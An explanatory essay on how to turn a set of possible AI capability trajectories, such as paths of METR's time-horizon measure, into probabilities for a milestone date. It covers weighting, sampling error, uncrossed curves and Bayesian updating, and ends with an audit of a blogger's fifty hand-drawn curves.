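# Estimating the chance of an AI capability milestone from a set of possible trajectories

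## From a set of trajectories to a probability

Forecasters often predict the year when an AI system will first be able to do some kind of work. Nobody knows that year, so a useful forecast spreads probability over many years. Forecasters can assign these probabilities directly, or they can set out many possible trajectories for the capability and use the share that reach the milestone by a given year as the probability. Climate scientists and epidemiologists also face the problem of turning a set of possible futures into a number.

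The method needs a few terms. A trajectory is one possible future path of a measured capability over time, and an ensemble is a set of trajectories considered together. The threshold is the level of the measure that counts as reaching the milestone. A trajectory's crossing year is the first year in which it reaches the threshold. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, a mathematical model of AI that speeds up AI research, puts the same idea in symbols. For a capability x(t) and a threshold y, the first-crossing time is

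T(y) = inf{t ≥ 0 : x(t) ≥ y},

the earliest time at which x stands at y or above it. A path that later falls back has still crossed. Every ensemble also has a window, the span of years it covers, and a trajectory that is still below the threshold when the window ends has an unknown crossing year.

### Ten curves

Suppose a forecaster has ten curves and a window that ends with 2050. Eight curves cross the threshold, in 2028, 2029, 2030, 2031, 2033, 2035, 2038 and 2042. Two do not cross by 2050. Each curve carries a weight, its share of the total probability, and the weights sum to one. Here every curve gets one tenth, though a forecaster who finds some curves more believable than others can weight them unequally. The rule for counting is short:

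chance by year Y = sum of the weights of all trajectories with a crossing year of Y or earlier.

Three curves have crossed by 2030, so the chance by 2030 is 30%. Six have crossed by 2035, which makes 60%.

| By the end of | Curves across | Chance | Cumulative curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0 | 0% | |
| 2028 | 1 | 10% | █ |
| 2029 | 2 | 20% | ██ |
| 2030 | 3 | 30% | ███ |
| 2031 | 4 | 40% | ████ |
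| 2033 | 5 | 50% | █████ |
| 2035 | 6 | 60% | ██████ |
| 2038 | 7 | 70% | ███████ |
| 2042 | 8 | 80% | ████████ |
| 2050 | 8 | 80% | ████████ |

These figures make a staircase when plotted against the year. It rises ten percentage points at each crossing and never goes down, because a curve that has crossed by 2030 has also crossed by 2035. The chance for a span of years is the height at the end of the span minus the height just before it begins. For 2031 through 2035, that is 60% minus 30%, or 30%. The staircase is level in 2036 and 2037 because ten curves are too few to put a crossing in every year, not because the forecaster rules those years out.

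The cumulative probability reaches only 80% by 2050 because two of the ten curves have not crossed the threshold by then. They might cross it in 2051, in 2200 or never. The forecaster can still give the chance of a crossing by any year up to 2050, but cannot give an average crossing year, since two of the curves have no known crossing year.

Drawing paths gives a person more to reason with than answering a question like "what is the chance by 2033?" by naming 30% or 60% directly. Each path has to start where the data stop and continue in some particular way. In *Scribble-based forecasting and AI 2027* (June 2025), the blogger dynomight found it plausible that a recent acceleration in AI would continue, but also that companies would stop spending ever-larger sums on training within a couple of years and progress would slow. Both possibilities are easy to draw as lines, though neither comes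 with a probability. Other people can then point to the lines they find silly. The same lines can also be used for any year in the window and for a higher or lower threshold.

Keeping six curves out of ten close to the present trend amounts to putting 60% on the trend continuing, so a forecaster who started with that number only gets it back, with some rounding. But many people do not start with a number. Hardly anyone could write down their probability distribution over every shape a curve could take, while coming up with one more believable curve is fairly easy. The resulting probability could still misrepresent their beliefs if the curves that come to mind are not a fair sample of them.

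### METR's time horizon

AI capability trajectories most often have the time horizon on the vertical axis. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced this measure, which comes from the non-profit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). An AI's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the AI is expected to succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%.

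Kwa and colleagues began by putting together 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, and METR enlarged the suite to 228 in January 2026. One of the shortest, which takes a person three seconds, is to identify which of four files is a shell script. One of the longer ones, which takes eight hours, is to make a tool for testing financial trades run 30 times faster. All the tasks are self-contained, and software scores the results.

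METR then pays skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to attempt the tasks against the clock. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which is calculated by averaging logarithms, so one very slow attempt raises it less than it would raise an ordinary average. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis by two statisticians at Berkeley, reports that 29% of the 228 tasks have an expert's estimate instead of a measured time. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, so the long end of the scale, which matters most for forecasts, rests mainly on estimates.

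Next, each AI model attempts each task several times, about eight in the original study, and every attempt counts as a success or a failure. Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer. For each model the researchers fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that here runs from near-certain success on very short tasks down to near-certain failure on very long ones:

chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t)).

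Here t is the length of the task, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1 and maps 0 to 0.5. Each model has its own fitted values of h and β. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how fast the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. As METR (2026) explains in a note on its modelling assumptions, β is also used to calculate the 80% horizon.

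The formula is easier to use as odds. With natural logarithms, the odds of success are (h / t)^β. A hypothetical model with a 50% horizon (h) of four hours and a slope (β) of one has even odds on a task of length (t) four hours, four-to-one odds (an 80% chance) on a one-hour task, and one-to-four odds (a 20% chance) on a 16-hour task. Its 80% horizon is therefore one hour, a quarter of its 50% horizon. This is similar to what Kwa and colleagues found in real models, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

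The 80% horizon comes from the same two-parameter curve as the 50% horizon, so it is not a separate measurement. Because that curve has to fit easy and hard tasks at once, a model that gets better at the hardest tasks can end up with a flatter curve and therefore a lower 80% horizon, as a January 2026 note from METR (2026) points out. Success rates can also vary widely among tasks near a model's 50% horizon, rather than being 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which always succeeded on about a third of the tasks close to its horizon, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

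### The logarithmic axis and the doubling time

METR plots each model's horizon against its release date. The horizons run from about two seconds for GPT-2 (2019) to many hours for models from 2026. On an ordinary axis, the early models would all lie along the bottom, so METR uses a logarithmic axis, on which equal distances represent equal multiplications. The step from one hour to two is as tall as the step from 100 hours to 200. A straight line on such a chart means exponential growth, as Lee (2026) notes in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*.

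Kwa and colleagues fitted a line to the logarithms of the time horizons against release date. Its slope gives the time horizon's doubling time, which was about seven months for 2019 to 2025. Nguyen and Fithian note that release dates aren't used to calculate the horizons, so the straightness of the line is an empirical finding.

Given a doubling time, we can calculate the crossing year. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on coding agents and the economics of software, uses thresholds of a skilled person's working day (8 hours), week (40), month (167) and year (2,000). A working year is 250 times as long as a working day, so going from one to the other takes about eight doublings, or 56 months at seven months each and 32 months at four. In superexponential growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the curve bends upward on a logarithmic axis. For example, if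 the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes a tenth less time than the one before, the total is about 40 months. If the ten curves above were paths of the time horizon, the curves that cross in 2028 and 2042 would differ mainly in how long their doublings take.

An error in the doubling time can move the forecast date more than an error in the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworks METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A systematic error as large as the spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is about 1.2 doublings, or eight months at the seven-month pace, whereas going from seven months per doubling to four moves the date by two years in the example above. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation ErnestScribbler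 tried, but the choice of tasks can change it more. When METR enlarged its task suite, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

Equal steps up the axis don't represent equal increases in difficulty, either. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task is for AI and compared this with the time it takes a human. They found that difficulty hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Getting from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI than getting from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold jumps and look the same on the chart.

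### What a long horizon leaves open

A long time horizon on software tasks is not the same as general ability. The horizon is measured in the hours a human would need, and AI agents usually finish faster, so it is not the time an AI can work unattended. METR's explanation of the measure compares the human standard to a new hire or freelancer who has never seen the project, which is a lower bar than an employee who knows it well. The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, which involve other people and results that no program can score. In METR's January 2026 note, horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

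METR has since tested models on less tidy tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November 2026, presents METR's evaluations of public models. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

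"The time horizon reaches 2,000 hours by 2035" and "AI can do most intellectual work by 2035" are different claims. A forecaster can get a probability for the time horizon claim by counting curves. Applying that probability to the claim about intellectual work requires a further assumption about what the time horizon represents, which adding more curves can't test.

### Drawn, simulated and collected

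People can draw trajectories by hand, simulate them on a computer, or collect existing ones, such as published scenarios. For example, dynomight sketched 50 curves over METR's data and treated them as a probability distribution. *The Customer Is the Builder* fits a trend line to the horizons of leading models, extends it to each threshold and notes the date, then repeats this on 10,000 random resamplings of the models. CFG, the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, has written five scenarios for advanced AI, which vary in how fast progress goes and whether one developer dominates. A written scenario may need interpretation before it has a crossing year.

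Any probability calculated from a set of trajectories is a degree of belief. The 30% in the ten-curve example is how strongly a forecaster who accepts those curves and weights should expect the milestone by 2030. Nobody can rerun the years to 2030 to see how often the milestone arrives. The 50% in a 50% time horizon, by contrast, summarises attempts that somebody ran and could run again.

The results of 10,000 simulation runs describe the program that produced them, though they can look like data about the world. *The Customer Is the Builder* describes its dates as an extrapolation that holds if the fitted trend continues, and its bands cover only the variation between the selected AI models. Kwa and colleagues also used 10,000 random perturbations to get a spread of dates for a one-month horizon. They wrote that most of their uncertainty came from future changes in the trend and the gap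 between test tasks and real work, which the calculation left out.

Some authors do not want their trajectories read as probabilities. Burtsev calls the simulated scenarios in *Recursive Criticality* conditional demonstrations, and CFG describes its scenarios as plausible and "not predictive". A reader can still estimate a probability by counting the scenarios that reach the milestone, but the reader is then choosing the weights, even if they are equal.

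## What the mathematics of counting allows

In symbols, the rule for counting gives the chance of a crossing by year t as

P(t) = Σ wᵢ, summed over the trajectories with Tᵢ ≤ t,

where wᵢ is the weight of trajectory i and Tᵢ is its crossing year. The same sum works for any event that a reader can check on a single curve. Juul, Græsbøll and colleagues (2020), in *Fixed-time descriptive statistics underestimate extremes of epidemic curve ensembles*, give an example from epidemic forecasting. If half the simulated curves have at least 300 new hospital patients a day for 20 days running, and all the curves are equally likely, the chance of such a stretch is 50%. An AI forecaster could count the curves with a two-year stall in the same way.

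### What equal weights assume

In the ten-curve example, the 30% chance by 2030 came from weighting every curve equally, and nothing about the curves requires that. A forecaster who puts all the weight on the three curves that cross by then gets 100%, and one who puts it all on the other seven gets 0%. Dividing the weight between the two groups can give any number in between, so if some curves cross by a given date and some do not, the curves alone are compatible with any probability from 0 to 1.

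The usual argument for equal weights is the principle of indifference, which treats possibilities as equally likely when we have no reason to prefer any of them. But the estimate depends on how the forecaster divides up the possibilities. If the forecaster redraws the curve that crosses in 2029 as two slightly different curves, the share crossing by 2030 rises from three in ten (30%) to four in eleven (36%), without any new evidence about AI.

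A more modest assumption is that no curve deserves more than r times the weight of any other. Say that k of the n curves cross by the year in question. Moving weight onto a crossing curve can only raise the probability, so the probability is lowest when every crossing curve has a weight of 1 and every other curve has a weight of r. The total is then k + r(n − k), which gives

lowest chance = k / (k + r(n − k)).

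Swapping the two weights gives

highest chance = rk / (rk + n − k).

For k curves out of n, equal weights give odds of k to n − k, and the forecaster may multiply or divide those odds by any factor up to r. With three curves out of ten and r = 2, the probability can range from 3/17 to 6/13, or 18% to 46%.

| Largest ratio between weights (r) | Chance by 2030 | Chance by 2035 | Median crossing year |
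|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 60% | 2033 |
| 2 | 18–46% | 43–75% | 2031 to 2038 |
| 5 | 8–68% | 23–88% | 2029 to after 2050 |
| 10 | 4–81% | 13–94% | 2028 to after 2050 |

The median here is the first year in which the cumulative probability reaches 50%. Even the moderate opinion that some curves are twice as believable as others leaves a seven-year range for the median. Only reasons for preferring some curves to others can narrow this range. Adding more curves would not, since 300 out of 1,000 gives the same range as three out of ten.

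Reweighting can't make up for a missing curve, either. None of the ten curves reaches the milestone by 2027, so the chance by 2027 is 0% under every set of weights. Katzav, Thompson and colleagues (2021) illustrate the same problem with a weather forecast in *On the appropriate and inappropriate uses of probability distributions in climate projections*. Five runs of a weather model show no rain ten days from now, so the forecast gives a 0% chance of rain, although forecasters know that the model is not fully reliable that far ahead. Someone planning an outdoor event might then not prepare for rain.

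### Effective number and sampling error

When a few curves hold most of the weight, the rest hardly affect the result. The effective number of curves measures this:

effective number = (Σw)² / Σw².

The effective number of curves is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. For ten equally weighted curves, it is 10. If one curve has ten times the weight of each of the other nine, the total is 19 and the sum of the squares is 109, so the effective number is 361/109, or about 3.3. The estimate is then roughly as noisy as one from three or four equally weighted curves. Milder differences have little effect. Doubling the weight of three curves out of ten lowers the effective number only to 8.9. The formula uses only the weights, however, so ten equally weighted near-copies of the same curve still count as ten.

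Noise matters when the curves are a random sample from some larger distribution, such as the output of a simulation that could run forever. Suppose somebody draws 50 independent curves with equal weights. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives a 95% band for the whole cumulative curve of plus or minus

√(ln 40 / 2n),

which is about 19 percentage points when n is 50. If 60% of the sample crosses by 2035, the band for that year runs from 41% to 79%. The margin for a single year, chosen in advance, is at most about 14 points, because the wider band has to hold in every year at once. Halving the margin takes four times as many curves. With 10,000 runs it is down to 1.4 points, and with ten it is 43.

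Rare outcomes are also easy to miss in a small sample. Dethier (2023), in *Against “Possibilist” Interpretations of Climate Models*, calculates that a sample needs 14 independent models to have even a 50% chance of including a result from a part of the distribution that holds 5% of the probability. A sample of ten would miss that part 60% of the time.

The band of 19 points accounts only for the difference between the sample and the distribution it came from. If a forecaster never considers that investment might dry up, drawing a million curves would narrow the band but not correct the omission. The band also assumes independent draws, but dynomight drew the fifty curves by hand, and someone who has just drawn a fast curve may well draw a slow one next for balance.

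### Curves that have not crossed

Two of the ten curves are still below the threshold when the window ends in 2050. Some forecasters leave such curves out and report a conditional percentile, computed from the rest. Half of the eight remaining curves cross the threshold by 2031, so the conditional median is 2031, two years before the unconditional median.

The difference can be much larger. Suppose that only the four earliest of the ten curves crossed. The conditional median would be 2029, even though the forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that the milestone will not arrive by 2050. The unconditional median could be reported only as "after 2050".

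A reader who knows what share of the weight crosses within the window can convert between conditional and unconditional percentiles. If that share is c, the unconditional median is the conditional percentile at 0.5/c. With c at 80%, that is the 62.5th percentile of the crossing curves, which is 2033. The conditional median also depends on where the window ends. If the forecaster extended the ten curves to 2100 and the last two crossed in the 2060s, the conditional median would move from 2031 to 2033, even though the forecast for the years before 2050 had not changed.

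Published dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost any intellectual work as well as people can, have this problem too. To set the pace of a baseline simulation, Burtsev cites a panel of 205 experts with a conditional median date of 2050 and a survey of 2,778 AI researchers with an aggregate 50% date of 2047. The two surveys define the milestone differently. Even if they used the same definition, we couldn't work out from the conditional median how likely the experts think AGI is by 2050 without also knowing the probability they give to the condition.

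The trajectories in a set sometimes end at different times. If one of the two uncrossed curves stopped in 2035, the chance by 2042 would be 80% or 90%, depending on what that curve would have done next. Common statistical methods for such incomplete records assume that the curves that stopped would have continued like the others. That assumption is doubtful if authors tend to end a scenario once progress in it has stalled.

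### Uncertain thresholds and several milestones

A forecaster may be less sure where the threshold lies than how the curves will go. The way to handle this is to give each possible threshold a probability qⱼ, count the curves separately for each one, and average the results:

P(t) = Σ qⱼ × Pⱼ(t).

When the threshold for AGI is uncertain, the chance of reaching it by a given date should be calculated for each possible threshold and then averaged. Averaging the thresholds first gives the wrong answer. In Burtsev's baseline, capability runs from 0 today to 1 at the limit of current methods, and it reaches level x after 24x/(1 − x) years. A threshold of 0.4 would take 16 years and a threshold of 0.6 would take 36. Someone who considers these two thresholds equally likely should therefore put the chance of AGI within 20 years at 50%. Using their average, 0.5, which is also the value Burtsev picks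 purely for illustration, would give 0%, because capability takes 24 years to reach that level.

The formula assumes that beliefs about the threshold don't depend on which curve turns out to be correct, but sometimes they do. If AI systems quickly mastered a set of test tasks, a forecaster might conclude that the tasks were too easy and that the real milestone lies higher on the scale. In that case, each combination of curve and threshold needs its own weight.

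Estimating the chance of reaching two milestones also requires whole trajectories. Suppose the chance by 2035 is 60% for one milestone and 30% for the other. The chance of reaching both could be anywhere from 0% to 30%. Multiplying the two chances gives 18%, which is right only if the milestones are independent. If both milestones are levels of the same measure, any trajectory that reaches the higher one has already passed the lower one, so the chance of reaching both is 30%. The share of trajectories that reach both milestones by 2035 gives this chance without any extra assumption.

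The time between milestones can vary even more than their dates. In Burtsev's simulation with the strongest feedback from AI to AI research, AGI comes after 4.5 years and superintelligence less than half a year later. With no feedback, AGI comes after 24 years and superintelligence 72 years later. Drawing the two dates separately could pair AGI after 4.5 years with superintelligence after 96, a combination that occurs in none of the simulations.

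### Bands drawn year by year

Charts of an ensemble often show a median line and a shaded band instead of the curves themselves. To make the band, the forecaster ranks the values of all the curves on each date separately and shades the area between, say, the 25th and 75th percentiles. Juul and colleagues found that such bands understate the extremes of whole curves.

In one illustration, the one million people on an imaginary island know everything about an approaching virus except when it will arrive. Their simulated epidemics differ only in starting date, and each peaks at more than 4,000 cases. On any given date, however, most of the curves are nowhere near their peaks. A band that summarizes the curves date by date therefore suggests a peak of only 2,000 to 3,000 cases, and the islanders prepare for that.

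The real data came from forecasts of hospital admissions in Denmark in 2020. By definition, a quarter of the curves lie above the 75th percentile on any date. But in a set of 500 curves based on the assumption that people would stop social distancing, 67% of the curves had peaks above the 75th percentile for the day on which they peaked. In two other sets, with milder assumptions, the figures were 38% and 54%.

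Juul and colleagues suggest ranking entire curves instead. In one version, the forecaster picks a few curves at random, marks the area they span, and gives a point to every curve that stays inside it from start to finish. After many repetitions, the curves with the most points are the most central, and the area spanned by the top half replaces the band. For a specific risk, they recommend counting the curves in which it happens.

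This problem affects crossing years less than peaks. If a measure never falls, like the longest time horizon any model has reached so far, the share of curves above the threshold in a given year equals the share that has crossed by then. If the measure can fall, the share above the threshold in 2035 leaves out any curve that crossed in 2032 and has since dropped back below it. The bands can also hide the shape of progress. If every curve stalls for two years but at a different time, the median line may rise steadily and not show that the forecaster is certain of a stall.

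### Weights from judgement

Forecasters have often chosen weights by judgement. In a well-known case, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) asked when developers would be able to afford enough computation to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that brings about major social and economic change. Nobody knew how much computation would be enough.

A guide by the research group Epoch AI explains the six hypotheses Cotra compared about how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI. One was all the computation performed by evolution since the first neurons. Another was the computation a human brain performs from birth to age 32. Three more started from the brain's processing power and differed in how much data it takes to tell whether a change has improved the AI, and the last involved the human genome. Cotra then used trends in prices and spending to estimate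 the probability that each amount would be affordable by a given year.

Cotra divided 90% of the weight among the six hypotheses and kept the other 10% for the possibility that all their estimates were much too low. The weights mattered a great deal because the estimates were so far apart. The median requirement for 2020 was about 10²⁸ operations under the brain-lifetime hypothesis and about 3 × 10³³ under the genome hypothesis, some 300,000 times as many. The resulting forecast centred on the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, finds that date no longer plausible, although most of the assumptions that critics had challenged held up.

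### Weights from data

Data can change the weights through Bayes' rule:

new weight ∝ old weight × probability of the data if that trajectory or hypothesis is true.

The forecaster then rescales the new weights so that they sum to one. Davidson (2021) used this rule in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* to estimate the chance of AGI by 2036. He imagines somebody who has been isolated since 1956, when AI research began, and who has heard only how much effort and computing power went into the field and that AGI has not arrived. In the simplest version, each year is a trial that might have produced AGI but did not.

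Laplace's rule of succession, an 18th-century answer to problems of this kind, treats every possible success rate as equally likely at the outset. After 64 failures it gives a chance of 1 in 66 for the next year and about 20% by 2036. But it also implies that AGI had a 50% chance of arriving in the very first year, which Davidson considered far too high. Davidson preferred a first-year chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. If the first-year chance is 1/X, the probability of N failures in a row in Davidson's main version works out to

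(X − 1) / (X − 1 + N).

If two hypotheses start with equal weights, one with a first-year chance of AGI of 1 in 100 and the other with 1 in 1,000, the probability of 64 years without AGI is 61% under the first and 94% under the second. Because the starting weights are equal, the new weights are proportional to these probabilities, which makes them 39% and 61%. This lowers the combined chance of AGI by 2036 from 5.2% to 4.4%. A hypothesis with a higher first-year chance loses much more weight. If a third hypothesis, with a first-year chance of 1 in 10, is included and each starts with a third of the weight, its share falls to 7%.

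Trajectories that never reach the milestone gain weight in the same way, because every year without it is consistent with them. Davidson gave a starting weight of 20% to the hypothesis that AGI is impossible. By 2020 that weight had grown to 29% if the alternative hypothesis gave AGI a first-year chance of 1 in 100, and to 67% if it gave 1 in 10. Davidson took the larger increase as a reason to distrust high first-year chances.

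The full calculation also measured trials by researcher effort and by computing power, and allowed for a later start to serious research.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-year chance | 1/1,000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Weight on counting years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Weight on counting researcher effort | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on counting computing power | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
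| AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |

Davidson acknowledged setting these starting weights by intuition, and Bayes' rule then adjusted them. The 8% is from 2021, when Davidson deliberately left out what AI systems could already do, so it is of interest now for its method. Davidson also calculated that the central estimate would drop to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by 2025.

When trajectories continue a measured trend from the point where METR's data end, Bayes' rule leaves their weights unchanged, because they share the same past and fit the existing data equally well. The next measurement can change the weights, but only once the forecaster has decided how large the measurement errors are. Suppose one curve misses a new data point by one standard error and another misses it by three. With normally distributed errors, the weight of the closer curve grows by a factor of about 55 relative to the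 other. If the errors are really twice as large, the factor should be only 2.7. Assuming errors that are too small will therefore quickly concentrate the weight on a single curve and bring the effective number of curves down towards one.

Forecasters should not count the same evidence twice. Davidson warns against giving a hypothesis a low starting weight because it predicted early success, since updating on the lack of early success already lowers that weight. Similarly, a forecaster who drew few fast curves because last year's progress was slow should not use last year's progress again to give those curves less weight.

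### Possible or probable

Some philosophers of science think the first step of this approach is mistaken, because a set of trajectories shows what could happen but not how likely it is. In *Fallacies in Scenario Reasoning*, Betz (2016) uses the term "frequency fallacy" for treating the share of models with some result, weighted or not, as a probability. The inference requires that all the models be equally likely at the outset, and that the set either span the whole range of possibilities or be a random sample of them. Betz finds no justification for any of these assumptions.

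Betz uses "fallacy" to mean an argument whose conclusion does not follow from its premises. The conclusion may still be true, and an extra premise can repair the argument if someone is willing to defend that premise. Betz also holds that a simulated path shows something is possible only if the assumptions behind it are consistent with what we know, and many models contain assumptions that their makers know to be false. A path's absence from the set does not show that it is impossible.

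Katzav and colleagues ask when a probability distribution is appropriate. One good basis is a long record of forecasts that people can compare with outcomes, as in weather forecasting. Another is a theory so well confirmed that we can use it to predict the size of the errors, as is sometimes possible with gravitational theory for the solar system. Climate projections have neither, and Katzav and colleagues would prefer climate scientists not to use probabilities there. Forecasts of AI milestones also seem to lack both, because a milestone arrives only once and no established theory links the length of software tasks to general ability.

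Katzav and colleagues favour possibility theory, which gives each outcome a number from 0 (impossible) to 1 (fully possible). The possibility of a group of outcomes is the highest value in the group, whereas its probability would be the sum of the outcomes' probabilities. Counting curves would therefore be no use, because ten curves that cross by 2030 would make a crossing by then no more possible than one such curve does. "By 2030" and "not by 2030" can also both have a possibility of 1.

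Possibility theory can also separate ignorance from evenly balanced evidence. *Possibilistic forecast verification* (2026) compares a statistician who gives a coin even odds after a hundred flips with a pundit who gives even odds on a match between two obscure teams that have never met. Both forecasts are 50:50 as probabilities, but in the paper's version of the theory, the match forecast gets lower values overall to show that it rests on very little evidence.

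Many Bayesian statisticians disagree. O'Hagan and Oakley, quoted in Betz's *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making* (2016), call probability "uniquely appropriate" in principle for every form of uncertainty. For a subjective Bayesian, the weights on the curves are the forecaster's own degrees of belief. This supplies the premise Betz found missing without relying on the principle of indifference, because someone who gives ten curves equal weights is stating an opinion, which others may reject. The coin and the match differ when new evidence arrives, since one more flip should barely change the statistician's mind, while a single match between the teams could change the pundit's a lot.

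Dethier defends probabilities for climate models on more practical grounds. Probabilities may overstate what we know, but bare possibilities understate it, and which error is worse depends on the purpose. Climate models going back to the 1970s did well at predicting how temperature responds to greenhouse gases, so their results should be given some weight. Researchers who find that their models produce too few extreme results can also correct the probabilities by widening the distribution, which they can't do with a list of possibilities.

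Katzav's *Arguing for and interpreting epistemic possibilities in climate science* (2025) holds that nobody can say how large such a correction should be. Around 2010, climate models could simulate a collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation, the currents that carry warm water north, only with about ten times the amount of fresh water that, by the best estimates, caused past collapses. This was a serious flaw, but scientists could not reliably work out how it affected projections for this century, because the models were their main tool for doing so. Katzav concludes that the resulting probabilities are unreliable to an extent that no one can quantify.

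For AI milestones, Katzav's objection is strong against anyone who presents a share of simulation runs as a finding about the world, but weaker against a forecaster who offers the same number as a personal opinion and shows the weights behind it. A planner choosing between preparations for 2030 and for 2045 can do more with that opinion than with knowing only that both dates are possible, unless the plan is to prepare for the worst case regardless of its probability.

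Imprecise probabilities are a compromise in which the forecaster gives a range instead of a single number, such as the range of 18% to 46% for three curves out of ten. Katzav and colleagues object that even a range covers only the futures that somebody thought to include. A forecaster can respond as Cotra did, by reserving a share e of the weight for trajectories outside the set. Since all or none of those might cross in time, a chance of P becomes a range from (1 − e)P to (1 − e)P + e. Reserving 10%, which is also a judgement, widens the range for 2030 to between 16% and 52%.

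## Fifty curves drawn by hand

In June 2025 the blogger dynomight applied the counting rule to fifty curves without using a simulation. The post responded to *AI 2027*, which forecast that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could plausibly arrive as early as 2027. One of the models behind that forecast extends METR's time horizon until it reaches a level at which an AI could carry out AI research itself. dynomight liked this framing because people who disagree about AGI can still argue about how fast a particular set of measurements will rise. But dynomight doubted that the mathematics added much, and drew possible future paths for the measurements by hand instead.

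The chart showed the 80% time horizons of AI models from the previous six years. Another blogger, titotal, had extracted the data from the figures in *AI 2027*. The highest 80% horizon METR had measured by then was about 20 minutes, according to tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of short posts on the forum LessWrong. From there, dynomight drew the 50 curves, each showing a future that seemed plausible, and weighted them equally.

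The *AI 2027* team had suggested that the task length needed was somewhere between one month and ten years. Their model gives each possible threshold a probability, whereas dynomight counted the curves separately for three fixed ones:

| | 1 month | 1 year | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of curves across by 2050 | 94% | 88% | 54% |
| 10th percentile of crossing dates | 2028.7 | 2029.5 | 2029.2 |
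| Median crossing date | 2032.3 | 2034.8 | 2037.7 |
| 90th percentile of crossing dates | 2039.3 | 2041.4 | 2045.0 |

The dates are in decimals, so 2028.7 is September 2028.

dynomight made no great claims for these particular curves and recommended the exercise mainly because it makes a forecaster's assumptions explicit. The post came with a small web tool, written entirely by AI, for readers who want to draw their own. It produces the chart and the table automatically, and it can save a set of curves to a file or load somebody else's. A reader who disagrees with the forecast can therefore start from the original fifty curves and redraw the ones that look wrong.

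### Auditing the table

The 10th-percentile date for ten years (2029.2) is earlier than the one for one year (2029.5). This would be impossible if the percentiles covered all 50 curves. Each curve has to pass one year before it reaches ten, so by any date, at least as many curves must have crossed the one-year threshold as the ten-year one.

The 90th percentiles have the same problem. A 90th percentile over all 50 curves would require 45 of them to cross the threshold by 2050, but only 44 reach one year by then and only 27 reach ten years. The table still gives 90th percentiles of 2041.4 for one year and 2045.0 for ten years, so each column must be calculated only from the curves that crossed by 2050.

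That also explains the odd order of the 10th percentiles. A tenth of 27 curves is about three, while a tenth of 44 is between four and five. A few very steep curves pass one year and then ten years soon after, and they make up a larger share of the 27 curves than of the 44.

Multiplying each conditional percentile by the share of curves that cross converts it to a share of all 50 curves. For the ten-year threshold, 54% of the curves cross, so the chance of a crossing by 2037.7 is half of 54%, or 27%, and the chance by 2045.0 is 90% of 54%, or 49%. The median over all the curves is therefore later than 2045, more than seven years after the conditional median in the table.

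| Threshold | Curves across by 2050 | Chance by the published median | Chance by the published 90th percentile | Median over all 50 curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 47 | 47% by 2032.3 | 85% by 2039.3 | about 2033 |
| 1 year | 44 | 44% by 2034.8 | 79% by 2041.4 | about 2036 |
| 10 years | 27 | 27% by 2037.7 | 49% by 2045.0 | between 2045 and 2050 |

The medians for one month and one year are interpolated between the published percentiles. They move by only about a year because most of the curves reach those two thresholds. Over all the curves, the median for ten years comes at least nine years after the median for one year, compared with about three years in the original table.

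The weights also matter most for the ten-year threshold. If some curves can count up to twice as much as others, the chance of reaching ten years by 2050 ranges from 37% to 70%. The range is 79% to 94% for one year and 89% to 97% for one month. Estimates for early dates are more sensitive to the weights than those last two ranges suggest. About five of the 50 curves reach one month by September 2028, and with the same limit on the weights, the chance of reaching it by then ranges from 5% to 18%.

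### What a formula would add

dynomight argued that simulations are worth building when a process follows well-understood rules and those rules have complicated consequences. Global temperature is a good example. Climate models combine clouds, sea currents, ice cover, land use and much else, and nobody could work through all those interactions in their head. An extreme case is Conway's Game of Life, in which a few simple rules for switching squares on a grid on and off lead to very elaborate patterns.

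To forecast the number of countries with nuclear weapons, dynomight would trust a simulation less than a skilled forecaster who starts from the past rate of nine more countries in 80 years and adjusts it by judgement. A simulation would have to cover Iran's decisions, the reactions of its neighbours, and decades of politics and technology, and a mistake in any part could spoil the result.

The *AI 2027* model that dynomight examined mostly projects one number, the best time horizon in each year, although AI progress could in principle justify a simulation in which money, computing power, data and better algorithms all affect each other. The forecaster still has to make up the model's inputs, and the formula makes them harder for readers to see. dynomight thought the mathematics made the forecast look weaker than it was, because critics could attack technical details without giving any reason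 to expect time horizons to stop rising.

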